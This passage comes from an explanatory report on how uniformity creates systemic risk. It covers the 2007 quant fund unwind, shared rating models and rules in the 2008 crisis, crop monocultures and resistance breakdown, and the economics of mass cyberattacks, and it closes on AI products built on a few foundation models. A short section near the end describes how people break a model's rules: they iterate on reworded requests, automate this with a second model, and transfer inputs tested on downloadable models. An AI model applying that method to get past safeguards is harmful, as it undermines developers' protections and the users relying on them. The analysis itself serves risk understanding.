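In the daily figures, the unwinding appears to begin on Tuesday. Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?: Evidence from Factors and Transactions Data*, used about 805 million trades to look for an earlier start. They ranked some 1,500 companies by five measures common among quantitative investors, such as how cheap a share is relative to the company's accounts and how well it has done over the past year. For each measure, they simulated a portfolio that owned the top tenth and shorted the bottom tenth.

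Trading volume is their most direct evidence. If funds were closing portfolios built on these measures, shares near the top and bottom of the rankings should have traded more than others. The five rankings never explained more than 5% of the differences in trading between companies before July, but they explained more than 10% in early August.

Khandani and Lo also ran a faster version of their first strategy, which bought the worst performers of the previous five minutes, shorted the best, and held both positions for five minutes. This is close to what a market-maker does, and it normally made money. They used its returns and those of the five portfolios to identify two bursts of selling, one from 10:45 to 11:30 am on 1 August and another from the market's opening on Monday 6 August until about 1:00 pm.

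The daily simulation made a profit that Monday, probably because many of the shares recovered before the close. Radian Group, a mortgage insurer, opened at $23.27, fell as low as $17.44 and closed at $23.23. News about mortgages may have caused some of that swing, but a 25% fall that reversed within the day looks more like the result of a hurried sale.

The five-minute strategy lost a little on Monday and Tuesday, then an average of 0.19% on each five-minute holding on Wednesday. Khandani and Lo suspect that market-makers had withdrawn. The official dealers on the New York Stock Exchange had a duty to keep trading, but by 2007 hedge funds were doing much of the same work and could stop whenever they liked. After two days of losses, some probably stopped, leaving fewer buyers to absorb the sales. Those who stayed did well. Positions that the daily strategy took based on Wednesday's prices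 gained 8.2% over the next five trading days, even without extra leverage.

### Why had the funds become so alike?

Quantitative funds searched the same historical data with similar methods and found the same patterns. Academics had published many of these patterns, including the tendency of cheap shares to do well and of recent trends to continue. Many funds also used the same commercial software, from firms such as MSCI Barra and Northfield, to measure and balance their risks. The founders of the most successful funds also had similar training, typically in computer science, mathematics or engineering.

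The strategies also attracted more money than they could profitably use. By the start of 2007, funds in the two relevant categories of one hedge-fund database managed more than $160 billion. The average daily return of Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. Those figures ignore trading costs, so no fund could have earned 1.38% a day, but the decline matches what managers reported.

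Investors still expected the old returns, and managers could provide them only by borrowing more. The simulated strategy would have needed leverage of about 9:1 in 2007 to earn as much as it had at 2:1 in 1998. Real funds commonly used between 4:1 and 10:1. They bought shares that had fallen and sold shares that had risen, which damped the market's swings and helped to make more leverage look safe.

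A fund that cut its leverage when its rivals did not would have earned less than they did and might have lost its investors. If all the funds had agreed to cut their leverage, each would have gained by breaking the agreement. Seed companies had faced much the same problem with Texas cytoplasm.

Khandani and Lo found further support for the crowding explanation in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. Their simulated strategy was profitable on most days that month. They suggest this was because fewer firms held both bonds and market-neutral share portfolios than in 2007, less money followed such strategies, and leverage was lower.

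### A failure without a defective model

Khandani and Lo imagine that several large funds own every share with an odd identification number and short every share with an even one. If one fund has to sell quickly, the others lose money, and this would happen whether the rule for choosing shares was arbitrary, like this one, or excellent. In August 2007, a fund could have had the best forecasts in the industry and still lost a quarter of its capital, because its losses depended on what other funds owned and how fast they sold it.

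This failure came almost entirely from coupling, so preventing it requires different measures from preventing a crop disease. Breeders could stop race T by removing the trait it exploited. The August 2007 losses could occur without any adversary searching for a weakness, and correcting their forecasts would not have protected the funds, which needed different holdings or less leverage. Khandani and Lo mention that predatory trading, in which rivals profit from a fund's forced sales, becomes more likely at such times, but the unwind hypothesis does not depend on it.

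The funds' risk models, unlike their forecasts, had a common fault. They estimated risk from past price movements, assuming that a fund was too small to affect prices. Each fund may have been that small, but together their trades moved prices. Banks' shared risk models had a related problem in 2008.

The damage was also easier to undo than a crop failure, because prices recovered within days without anyone replacing the strategy. Khandani and Lo think the recovery was quick because the shares traded on public exchanges, where other investors could see that prices had become too low or too high. Funds that had already sold did not benefit, and some closed for good.

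### How good is the evidence?

Nobody has shown from the funds' own records who sold first or why. Khandani and Lo call their conclusions tentative and admit the first sale may have been voluntary. Several managers, worried by the mortgage news, may each have decided to reduce their leverage without realising how many others held the same shares. Khandani and Lo wrote in their first paper that people in the industry already knew what had happened, but they withdrew this claim in their second because even those people may have seen only their own part of it.

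The simulated strategy would lose money in any week when prices kept moving in one direction, so its losses alone don't prove an unwind. The rebound is better evidence, because prices should have stayed at their new levels if bad news about the companies had moved them. The pattern across companies also suggests an unwind. From Tuesday to Thursday the unleveraged strategy lost about 9% among some groups of medium-sized companies, where quantitative funds would have found the best opportunities. It lost 3.5% among the largest companies and made money among the smallest, whose shares are too hard to trade in bulk.

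Researchers at two banks reached similar conclusions at the time. According to Khandani and Lo, Lehman Brothers published an analysis on 9 August blaming funds for cutting leverage together, and Goldman Sachs's investment arm found signs of the same selling in Japan and Europe. The withdrawal of market-makers is less certain. Khandani and Lo infer it mainly from how much losses grew on Wednesday, although the rankings explained about as much of the trading as they had earlier in the week.

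### Crowded funds in 2026

Funds of different kinds lost money together again in the autumn of 2026, when investors sold shares linked to AI. HedgeCo.Net's *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) reports figures from Goldman Sachs, which lends to many hedge funds and can see much of their trading. From the Covid pandemic to the end of 2025, stock-picking, quantitative and multi-strategy funds never all lost more than 0.8% on the same day. By mid-October 2026, this had happened three times that year, on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October.

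An index of market-neutral funds, which are supposed to be independent of the market, lost 2.48% in October, its worst October on record, while the S&P 500 lost 0.87%, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*. Reuters' *Trend hedge funds saw worst week since 2024 as AI stocks fell* (2026) reported that trend-following funds also had their worst week in two years that month.

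Crowding probably contributed to hedge fund losses in autumn 2026, but the case is less clear than August 2007. In 2007 the funds lost money on two days when the market rose and nothing else seemed to be wrong. In October 2026 plenty of news could explain falling prices, including high American inflation and doubts about whether spending on AI would pay off. Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* lists crowded technology holdings as one cause, alongside geopolitical shocks and turmoil in credit markets. The losses were also spread over weeks, without a rebound like that of 10 August 2007. Hedge funds lost more than 3% in the week to 20 November, their worst week since April 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*.

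One step in the unwind hypothesis recurred after the October losses, when funds cut their leverage at the fastest pace since March, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*. To cut leverage, a fund generally has to sell shares it owns and buy back shares it has shorted, whatever it thinks of their prices.

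## How did shared risk models and rules contribute to the 2008 crisis?

The mortgage losses that probably set off the share sales of August 2007 nearly brought down the global banking system a year later. Many banks had bought or kept securities based on American home loans because credit rating agencies rated the securities almost risk-free. The agencies used similar models, and regulators and investors relied on their ratings, so the same mistake affected banks in many countries. Researchers disagree about how much of the crisis this shared reliance explains.

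### Making safe securities out of risky loans

Securitisation turns a pool of loans into securities that investors can buy. A bank transfers the loans to a separate legal entity, which pays investors from the borrowers' repayments. The entity usually issues several classes of security, called tranches, that absorb losses in a fixed order. The junior tranche loses money first, and the senior tranche loses money only after the others are worthless.

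Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, use two bonds to show how the risk of a senior tranche depends on whether bonds default together. Each bond pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and has a 10% chance of defaulting. A bank pools them and issues two tranches of $1 each. The junior tranche fails if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche fails only if both do. If the bonds default independently, the junior tranche fails 19% of the time and the senior tranche 1%. If they always default together, the senior tranche fails 10% of the time and is no safer than either bond.

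Bankers can then repeat the process. If they pool two of these junior tranches, from separate pairs of bonds, they can create a new senior tranche that fails only 3.6% of the time, again assuming independence. Securities of this general kind are called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and a CDO made up of tranches of other CDOs is called a CDO². The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, describes how CDO managers bought the lower-rated tranches of mortgage securities and divided them into new tranches, some with the top rating, AAA. About 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds.

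### From single defaults to joint defaults

A rating agency could estimate from past records how often one kind of loan would default. To rate a tranche, it also had to know how likely many loans were to default together, and it had little data on that. In *On Default Correlation* (Li, 2000), the statistician David Li proposed using a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into one. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that borrower i defaults by time t, the probability that borrower 1 defaults by t₁, borrower 2 by t₂ and so on is

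F(t₁, …, tₙ) = C(F₁(t₁), …, Fₙ(tₙ))

where C is the copula. Li took the idea from actuaries, according to MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'*, a history that draws on 114 interviews with people in the market. The actuaries had used copulas to value pensions for married couples, because the death of one spouse makes the other's death more likely.

The Gaussian copula links defaults as if each borrower had a hidden score drawn from a bell curve. A borrower defaults if the score falls below a threshold, which is −1.28 for a 10% chance of default. The scores of any two borrowers have a correlation r. With that threshold, two borrowers both default in 1% of cases if r = 0, 2.2% if r = 0.3 and 3.9% if r = 0.6. The failure correlation ρ between the defaults themselves is lower than r, at about 0.13 when r = 0.3 and 0.32 when r = 0.6.

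The Gaussian copula combines every reason that two borrowers might default together into one number, their correlation, and users often chose the same number for every pair. In *Theoretical Problems in Credit Portfolio Modeling*, Li (2023) still described the Gaussian copula with one correlation as current market practice.

The three main rating agencies all used models from this family. Standard & Poor's introduced one in 2001 that assumed a correlation of 0.3 between two securities backed by the same kind of loan, such as subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit), as MacKenzie and Spears (2014) report in *'A device for being able to book P&L'*. The model used the same figure for two companies in the same industry. The figure was largely a matter of judgement, and it was probably much too low for mortgage securities, which all depended on American house prices.

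### What a small error does

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds to find out how much such errors matter. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half their money if it did. The default correlation was 0.2 within a pool and zero between pools. In each pool, the junior tranche absorbed losses up to 6% of the pool's value, the middle or "mezzanine" tranche absorbed the next 6%, and the senior tranche absorbed any further losses. They then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches into a CDO² with the same three layers. The table shows the effect of doubling the default rate to 10%.

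| Security | Rating at a 5% default rate | Fall in expected payoff at 10% | Rating at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | – | 2.6% | – |
| Junior tranche | None | 55% | None |
| Mezzanine tranche | BBB− | 8% | CCC |
| Senior tranche | AAA | 0.01% | A range |
| Mezzanine tranche of the CDO² | AAA | 50% | Too low to rate |

The ordinary senior tranche lost its top rating but almost none of its value. The AAA tranche of the CDO² lost half its value because the CDO² contained only mezzanine tranches, which are thin slices that a modest rise in losses can wipe out. An error in the correlation had a similar effect. Raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.6 left the expected payoff of the whole pool unchanged but cut the expected payoff of the same CDO² tranche by 25%.

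Real CDOs were probably more fragile than this, because a fall in house prices could hit every pool at once. CDOs backed by other structured securities also became common, rising from 2.6% of CDOs in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

The agencies' errors were also large. In March 2007, staff at the agency Fitch told an investment firm that their model assumed house prices would keep rising, and that it would break down completely if prices fell by 1 or 2% a year for an extended period. Most of the agencies' data on subprime loans came from years when prices had risen almost continuously.

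Ratings measured how likely a security was to default or how much it would lose, but even a correct rating did not show whether those losses would come in a recession. Individual borrowers' defaults average out in a large pool of loans, so the pool's senior tranche fails mainly in a severe recession, when banks' other investments are also losing money. Two banks could own different AAA securities and still be exposed to the same recession, much as corn farmers with different hybrids were exposed to the same fungus.

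*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA. In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 14% of the AAA tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and other consumer loans, according to Bank for International Settlements figures cited by Coval and colleagues. A Senate subcommittee called inaccurate AAA ratings "a key cause of the financial crisis" (HousingWire, *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*). Downgrade counts somewhat overstate the damage, because a tranche can lose its AAA rating and still pay almost everything it owes.

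### Rules that spread the same judgement

Ratings mattered so much partly because rules referred to them. Many investment managers could buy few or no securities below a certain rating. Coval and colleagues note that the Basel rules, international standards for how much capital banks must have to absorb losses, required only half as much capital for AAA securities as for other investment-grade ones. A bank could increase its profits by choosing the AAA securities with the highest yields, which were often mortgage CDOs. When the ratings proved wrong, banks that had followed the rules were short of capital at the same time.

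The second version of the rules, Basel II, also let large banks calculate their required capital from their own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default. Banks had to put these estimates into a common formula, which was based on an early Gaussian copula model and used correlations set by regulators. This part of Basel II came too late to cause the lending boom, because banks began to apply it only in 2007 and 2008.

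Since the 1990s, regulators had let banks use another kind of internal model, which estimates value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, typically 1%. If daily returns follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a portfolio worth V has a VaR of about 2.33σV. A bank that limits its VaR to $10 million can hold about $430 million of shares when σ is 1%. If σ doubles to 2%, it has to sell half of them to stay within the limit.

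The funds of August 2007 reached their leverage limits only after losing money, but a VaR limit can force a bank to sell before it has lost anything, because measured volatility has risen. If twenty banks have the same limit and measure volatility in the same way, they all have to sell at the same time. Their sales move prices, which raises measured volatility and tightens the limit again. The economists Avinash Persaud and Jon Danielsson warned of this years before the crisis. How much this feedback contributed to the losses of 2008 is hard to measure, because a bank that sells in a falling market may be obeying its risk limit, raising cash for its lenders or reacting to fear.

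### Safer banks in a less safe system

Standard advice is for a bank to spread its money over many assets. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) studies the problem this creates for a regulator. Diversifying makes each bank safer, but if all banks diversify in the same way, they are more likely to fail together.

Haldane and May, in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, give a simple model. Andrew Haldane was an economist at the Bank of England, and Robert May was an ecologist at Oxford. There are N banks and N unrelated assets, and a bank that holds only one asset fails with probability ε. If each bank holds a different asset, they all fail together with probability εᴺ. If every bank instead holds an equal share of every asset, the banks are identical, and the probability that they all fail is

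Nᴺεᴺ / N!

The formula is easiest to derive with two banks. Suppose each asset ends the year worth between $0 and $1, with every value equally likely, and a bank fails if it has less than 10 cents for each dollar it invested. A bank with one asset then fails 10% of the time. A bank that holds half of each of two assets fails if the two are worth less than 20 cents in total. On a graph with one asset's value on each axis, those outcomes form a triangle with two sides of 0.2. The probability of failure is the triangle's area, 0.2 × 0.2 / 2, or 2%.

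| | Each bank fails | Exactly one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One asset each | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| Half of each asset | 2% | 0% | 2% |

Sharing makes each bank a fifth as likely to fail but makes it twice as likely that both fail. Whether that is better depends on how much worse it is to lose both banks than one. If one failure does 1 unit of harm and a double failure does K units, the expected harm is 0.18 + 0.01K for the separate banks and 0.02K for the identical ones. The identical banks are better if K is below 18. A double failure could do more harm than that if the second bank would otherwise have taken over the first one's customers and kept lending.

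The trade-off grows with the number of banks. With five banks and the same 10% risk, sharing assets reduces each bank's chance of failure to about 0.03%, but makes the failure of all five 26 times as likely as if they held different assets. A supervisor who examines one bank at a time would see only the lower risk of individual failure.

The model assumes that assets are unrelated, so spreading money across them reduces each bank's risk. But mortgage CDOs all depended on house prices, so banks that bought many of them before the 2008 crisis became more alike without becoming much safer.

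### What the modellers knew

Li's formula drew the most public blame for the crisis. Wired's *The formula that killed Wall Street* said that everybody "from bond investors and Wall Street banks to ratings agencies and regulators" had adopted it. MacKenzie and Spears think it is wrong to focus on Li. The ratings agencies mostly used simpler models related to Li's, and Standard & Poor's moved to a full copula only in December 2005.

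MacKenzie and Spears also found that modellers were aware of the Gaussian copula's flaws. They interviewed eight modellers before the crisis. Five gave a view of the copula, and one of them called it "fundamentally flawed". Four of the five were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it, and the fifth admitted that it underestimated extreme events.

Banks kept using the standard model because other banks used it. A trader who sold a ten-year contract wanted to record the expected profit, and earn a bonus on it, on the first day. Accountants were more likely to allow this if the valuation came from the standard model. A bank with a better model would also have had trouble profiting from it. The model would recommend different hedges (trades that offset a risk), and these could lose money for years while other banks still set prices with the standard one. J.P. Morgan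 staff developed the version that became standard, but the bank adopted it internally only a year later, after its competitors had.

The specialists who used these models at investment banks sometimes lost a billion dollars, which a large bank can survive. The ruinous losses came from mortgage CDOs, which cost Citigroup $34 billion, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and the Swiss bank UBS $22 billion. Other departments, with less interest in modelling, often handled these securities and relied on the agencies' ratings. MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed mortgage CDOs which correlation model it used, and found that it had none of its own.

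People also exploited the rating models. The agencies let bankers download their software, so a bank could check a security's rating before creating it. Two people told MacKenzie and Spears they had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding pools that would still produce large AAA tranches. A high yield usually means that investors consider a security risky, so these programs tended to pick loans whose risk the rating model underestimated. Each flaw the programs found could affect every investor who relied on the rating.

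### Borrowing, runs and incentives

Heavy short-term borrowing, rather than shared models, explains why losses on one kind of security threatened whole banks. Large American investment banks had assets worth around thirty times their capital in 2007, so a fall of little more than 3% in the value of those assets would wipe out their capital. They also funded long-term investments with loans that they had to renew every few days or weeks. When lenders could not tell which banks held bad securities, many stopped renewing the loans.

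Haldane and May report that many people consider this shortage of loans the most important feature of the crisis. They explain that it spread easily because when a bank calls in its loans to save cash, its borrowers tend to call in theirs, so the shortage does not shrink as it passes from bank to bank. When a bank fails, by contrast, its creditors share the loss, so the damage to each is smaller.

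Many people also had reasons to ignore what they knew. The bank that created a security paid for its rating, and Moody's earned 44% of its revenue in 2006 from rating structured products. One rating agency analyst wrote in an email that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Loans with little or no documentation became more common, which made it easier for borrowers and brokers to lie about incomes, and even a better copula would have produced wrong answers from false data.

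### How much can uniformity explain?

The case for uniformity as a cause is strongest for the $115 billion that those four firms lost on mortgage CDOs. Without AAA ratings, many investors could not have bought these securities, and banks would have needed more capital to hold them. Shared ratings therefore explain much of why one error hurt so many large firms. Common risk limits probably added to the selling that followed. Neither explains why house prices fell or why banks had borrowed so much for such short periods. Uniformity was thus an important cause of the crisis, but probably not the largest.

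More varied rating models might not have helped much, because the banks that created securities chose which agencies rated them and could have taken each deal to whichever agency's model gave the highest rating. Variety among the buyers' models looks more useful. Goldman Sachs estimated the risk of mortgage CDOs from market prices, while other banks relied on past defaults. Goldman began to leave the subprime market late in 2006 and came through the crisis with little financial damage. MacKenzie and Spears suspect that its different method was part of the reason, but lawsuits against Goldman kept them from interviewing the people involved.

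## How do pathogens and attackers find weaknesses that many share?

A late frost kills the same proportion of a tender bean variety whether farmers plant it on 5% or 80% of their land. A fungus that feeds on the variety does more harm as the variety becomes more common, because the fungus has more plants to multiply on and mutations that help it attack them spread faster. An adaptive exploiter such as this fungus can therefore raise p, the chance that any one unit fails, and with it the average loss.

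### Why common hosts lose their advantage

Suppose a fungus spreads from each infected plant to 20 others when every plant its spores reach is susceptible. Two new strains appear, one that can infect only a variety making up 80% of the plants and another that can infect only a variety making up 5%. If the spores land at random, each plant infected with the first strain infects 16 more (20 × 0.8), while each plant infected with the second infects one (20 × 0.05). Starting from one infected plant each, the first strain infects about a million plants in the fifth generation (16⁵), and the second infects one. The second strain would die out if its host variety made up less than 5% of the plants.

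Real epidemics grow more slowly because the fungus runs out of healthy plants. Spores also tend to land nearby, so the fungus may still spread easily through a variety that covers 5% of a county if farmers sow whole fields with it.

Biologists have observed parasites selecting against common host types in animals. Koskella and Lively (2009), in *Evidence for Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection During Experimental Coevolution*, kept freshwater snails with and without a parasitic worm that sterilises them. The initially most common snail type declined only where the worm was present. It also became more susceptible to the worms that evolved alongside it.

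The disadvantage of being common can take time to appear. *The Cost of Being Common* (2009) followed water fleas in lakes and found that the most common clone often had fewer infections than expected from its share of the population. Over later generations that clone declined, but only in populations with parasites. A common type may therefore look unusually healthy shortly before parasites cause it to decline.

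When a common host declines in the wild, it makes room for rarer ones, and parasites have to adapt again. Farmers, however, decide which crops are common, and they may keep sowing a variety after a pathogen has adapted to it. The National Research Council cites Sonalika, a wheat that Indian authorities stopped recommending because it was susceptible to leaf rust. Farmers still planted it over vast areas because it ripened early and its grain had a desirable colour.

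### Boom and bust in resistant crops

Breeders often protect a crop with a single gene that has a large effect. McDonald and Linde (2002), in *Pathogen Population Genetics, Evolutionary Potential, and Durable Resistance*, explain how such genes work and why they fail. The gene produces a receptor that detects a particular molecule from the pathogen and sets off a defence, which often kills the infected cell and stops the infection. If a mutation changes or removes that molecule, the plant does not react in time. When farmers plant the resistant variety over a large area (the "boom"), mutants that can infect it multiply and the protection disappears (the "bust"). The plants have not changed, and their gene still works against the old strains.

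A large pathogen population is likely to already contain a mutant that can overcome a crop's resistance gene. McDonald and Linde expect that, at a mutation rate of one in 100,000, a population of a million would contain 10 such mutants and a population of 100 million would contain 1,000. If a breeder combined two resistance genes and the pathogen needed a separate mutation for each, only one individual in 10 billion would have both by chance. A population of 100 million would then have a 1% chance of containing one. But sexual reproduction can defeat the strategy of combining genes, because it brings together mutations that arose in different individuals.

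Single-gene resistance tends to fail soonest against windborne pathogens such as rusts and powdery mildews. Many of these fungi reproduce both sexually and asexually. Sexual reproduction creates new combinations of genes, and asexual spores then carry exact copies of the most successful combinations over long distances. One breeding population may cover a continent, so a mutant from one field can reach farms where it would never have arisen.

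Resistance that depends on many genes with small effects usually lasts longer than resistance from a single gene, though it seldom gives complete protection. *Guiding deployment of resistance in cereals using evolutionary principles* (Burdon, Barrett and colleagues, 2014) reports that several single genes stopped protecting canola, an oilseed crop, against the fungal disease blackleg within three to five years, while resistance based on many genes was still working in Europe and Australia.

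A recent bust in British wheat involved *Yr15*, a gene that breeders transferred from wild emmer, a relative of wheat, in the late 1980s. According to *First Large-Scale Breakdown of Yr15 Resistance to Wheat Yellow Rust*, the gene gave nearly complete protection against yellow rust for more than three decades. In early 2025, severe rust appeared in north-east England on varieties with the highest resistance ratings. *Winter Wheat Yellow Rust in Spring 2025* (2025), a bulletin from the British crop research organisation Niab, found that varieties with *Yr15* made up 58.7% of the certified seed market. These varieties had different names, like the corn hybrids of 1970, but depended on the same gene. Another 30% of the market consisted of varieties that nobody had tested for it.

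Niab tested 24 samples of the rust in detail and found that about three quarters could overcome *Yr15* (Niab, *Wheat Rusts*, 2026). The new strain seems to have arisen by mutation from rust already established in Britain. By the 2026 season, observers had found rust that overcomes *Yr15* in 13 European countries (Global Rust Reference Center, *Onwards spread of Yr15-virulence in Europe in 2026*, 2026). About half of that year's British wheat crop was still vulnerable (Farmers Weekly, *Yellow rust resistance blamed on dominant wheat varieties*, 2026).

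Niab says the wide planting of *Yr15* put heavy pressure on the fungus to evolve. This is plausible, but nobody can say how long the gene would have lasted on a smaller area. It also remained effective far longer than most single genes do against a rust, so the time pathogens take to overcome a common host's resistance varies.

### When is an exploit worth building?

A fungus mutates at random, and the mutations that work spread. A human attacker can choose a popular target before doing any work, as the xz attacker probably did. An attacker who wants money will build an exploit (a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw) if

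N × s × v × g > C

N is the number of possible targets, s is the share that use the system with the flaw, v is the fraction of those that the attacker can reach and break into, g is the average gain per target broken into, and C is the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit.

The table compares a system used by 5% of a million computers with one used by 80%. In this hypothetical example, an attack succeeds on one in a hundred of the computers with the flaw and earns $50 each time.

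| Share using the system | Successful attacks | Total gain | Profit if the exploit costs $100,000 | Profit if it costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | $25,000 | −$75,000 | $5,000 |
| 80% | 8,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 | $380,000 |

If an exploit costs $100,000, the attacker breaks even when 20% of the computers use the system. The makers of the popular system could spend more on security, but they would have to make their system 16 times as expensive to exploit as the rare one to offset the larger number of victims.

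A rare system is safe from this attacker only while exploits are expensive. If an exploit costs $20,000, the break-even share falls to 4%, and even the system used by 5% is worth attacking. According to the blogger lucavauda in *Failure got cheap*, Carlini and colleagues used a similar formula in a 2025 paper on language models. They argued that if the cost of finding and exploiting flaws collapses, attackers will profit from targets that were previously not worth the effort.

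The calculation applies to attackers who want to make money from many victims, but a spy who wants one company's files may pay $100,000 to break into a system that almost nobody else uses.

### Why many flaws are never attacked

Most Internet users appear to suffer no harm from attacks in a given year, which suggests that attackers don't use every weakness available to them. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains that a large-scale attack has to be profitable on average. In one of its examples, an attacker could get into a customer's bank account by learning the name of the customer's dog. Learning that one name might pay off, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

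Suppose an attacker spends $5 per person to find out their dog's name, and one name in a thousand opens an account containing $2,000. The average gain is $2 per person, so the attacker loses money, and attacking more people increases the loss because the attacker has to research each one separately. With a flaw in shared software, the attacker pays most of the cost once and can then use the same exploit on every copy. Uniformity can therefore make an attack profitable even when each victim yields little.

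Attackers also ignore most software flaws. A study reported in Axios' *Why hackers ignore most security flaws* (2019) found that hackers had used only 5.5% of the flaws researchers had discovered. That figure omits undetected attacks, and it dates from before AI could do much of the work of writing exploits.

Allodi, Massacci and Williams, in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, attribute this restraint to the large initial effort of developing an exploit. Their model predicts that mass attackers will mostly use one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit and be slow to adopt new ones. Records of real mass attacks supported all three predictions. Users of a popular program are still at risk, because an attacker needs only one reliable flaw.

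### A forecast for pinto beans

If uniformity attracts pathogens that can adapt to it, it should be possible to predict where epidemics will strike. In the 1970s a researcher named Adams, who had helped write the 1972 report on the vulnerability of American crops, tried to do this for dry beans. According to the National Research Council, Adams measured how similar varieties were in 36 chemical and agronomic traits, then combined the results with the area planted with each variety to calculate a homogeneity index for every bean-growing state. Adams assumed that a pathogen would adapt faster and infect more plants where the beans were more alike.

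The model Adams published in 1977 suggested that pinto beans had the highest epidemic risk of any dry bean, and that Colorado and Wyoming were the most exposed states. Within five growing seasons, a rust epidemic struck pinto beans in both states. Farmers in the region lost 25 to 50% of their yields in 1981 and 1982, and the damage in 1982 alone was $15 million to $20 million. Most pinto growers had kept planting susceptible varieties until the epidemic.

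The forecast was impressive, but it is only one case, which the National Research Council calls unique. The 1972 report had also described American wheat as highly vulnerable, yet by 1993 the United States had not had a widespread epidemic of stem rust, one of wheat's most serious diseases, since the late 1950s. Adams's index measured general similarity, which helps predict an epidemic only if varieties that are alike in other ways also share their susceptibility. The American chestnut, for example, would have scored as diverse on such an index.

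### Does diversity reduce disease in other species?

*Host genetic diversity limits parasite success beyond agricultural systems* (Ekroth, Rafaluk-Mohr and King, 2019) combined 67 results from 23 studies of species other than crops. Parasites did worse in genetically diverse populations by about 0.35 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Diversity protected hosts against microparasites, such as bacteria and viruses, but not against larger parasites, and the protection appeared in field studies but not in laboratory studies.

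Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, drew on 102 studies. In experiments, diversity reduced parasitism by about half in crops and by about 20% in other species. They did not find that this effect varied consistently with the type of parasite or the setting, so the exceptions Ekroth and colleagues reported may not apply generally.

In surveys of wild populations, however, the average correlation between diversity and parasitism was close to zero. One possible explanation is selection. Parasites that attack common types help rare types survive, so a heavily infected population may become more diverse. A survey at a single point in time cannot separate this effect from the protection that diversity provides.

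*Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model* (Paplauskas, 2026) reanalysed 211 results from animals and bacteria to study both the average level of infection and how much it varied between populations. Diversity reduced average parasite success by 0.29 standard deviations, but the reduction was statistically clear only for parasites that infect a single host species. Diversity showed no overall effect on variability relative to the average, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

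This differs from accidents, where correlation changes the spread of losses but not the average. Paplauskas suggests that the result depends on how varied the parasites are. A single strain will do very well in a uniform population if it matches the hosts and badly if it does not, so outcomes vary widely. If many strains are present, one of them will probably match, so uniform populations will do badly more consistently. The data tend to support this, but nearly all the tests with uniform parasites took place in laboratories, so the setting could explain the difference.

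### What an adaptive exploiter needs

An adaptive exploiter needs variation among its attempts, feedback on which ones worked, a short time between attempts, and many targets that share the weakness. The corn blight fungus had all four in 1970. The optimisation programs that bankers ran against the rating agencies' models also met these conditions, so an exploiter need not be alive or hostile. An accidental programming error may affect just as many users, but it does not adapt because it lacks the first three conditions.

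Attacks on AI models can easily meet all four conditions. A person who wants a model to break its rules can reword a request, see from the answer whether it worked and try again within seconds. A second AI model can produce the rewordings automatically. If many products use the same model, a wording that works in one may work in others, unless their makers have added different safeguards.

A developer can weaken the feedback an attacker gets by limiting the number of attempts or closing suspicious accounts. But inputs that mislead one model often mislead others, including models from different companies. An attacker may therefore be able to practise on a freely downloadable model, where nobody can see or limit the attempts, and use only the successful inputs against the real target.

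## What do AI systems built on a few foundation models share?

AI products can fail together because they use the same foundation model, because their models were built with related data, methods or earlier models, or because unrelated models reach customers through the same tools and cloud companies. Each kind of sharing resembles a different precedent. Switching to another model supplier protects against some shared flaws but not others.

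Products that use the same model can share its weaknesses, as plantations of Gros Michel bananas shared a vulnerability to Panama disease. Developers often have no copy of the model, so their programs send text to its owner over the Internet and get an answer back. A change to the model can therefore reach all of these products at once. The products may still behave differently, depending on how their developers adapted the model.

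AI models with related origins are like the corn hybrids of 1970, which came from competing companies but had the same cytoplasm. Two developers may train their models on much the same web pages, use the same training methods or start from the same freely available model, and customers cannot tell this from the models' names.

AI systems can depend on the same tools and cloud services, just as many programs depend on OpenSSL or Log4j. The attack on LiteLLM could expose a company's access keys for several model suppliers at once. If two rival models run in the same cloud company's data centres, one faulty update there could stop both, even if the models never make the same mistake.

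### How concentrated is use?

A few foundation models underpin products in many fields, but it is hard to find out how many decisions depend on each one. Some figures exist for hiring. In 2021 HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, had 700 client companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100 list of the largest American firms, according to figures Bommasani cited. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2023 its clients included over 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies. HireVue's purchase of Modern Hire, another hiring-software company, may explain part of the increase.

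A long HireVue outage could delay hiring at thousands of employers. But Bommasani and colleagues warn that market share is a poor measure of whether the same people face rejection everywhere. One company's models may differ from each other, and models from different companies may reject the same applicants. To find out, researchers have to compare the models' decisions.

### Do different models give the same wrong answers?

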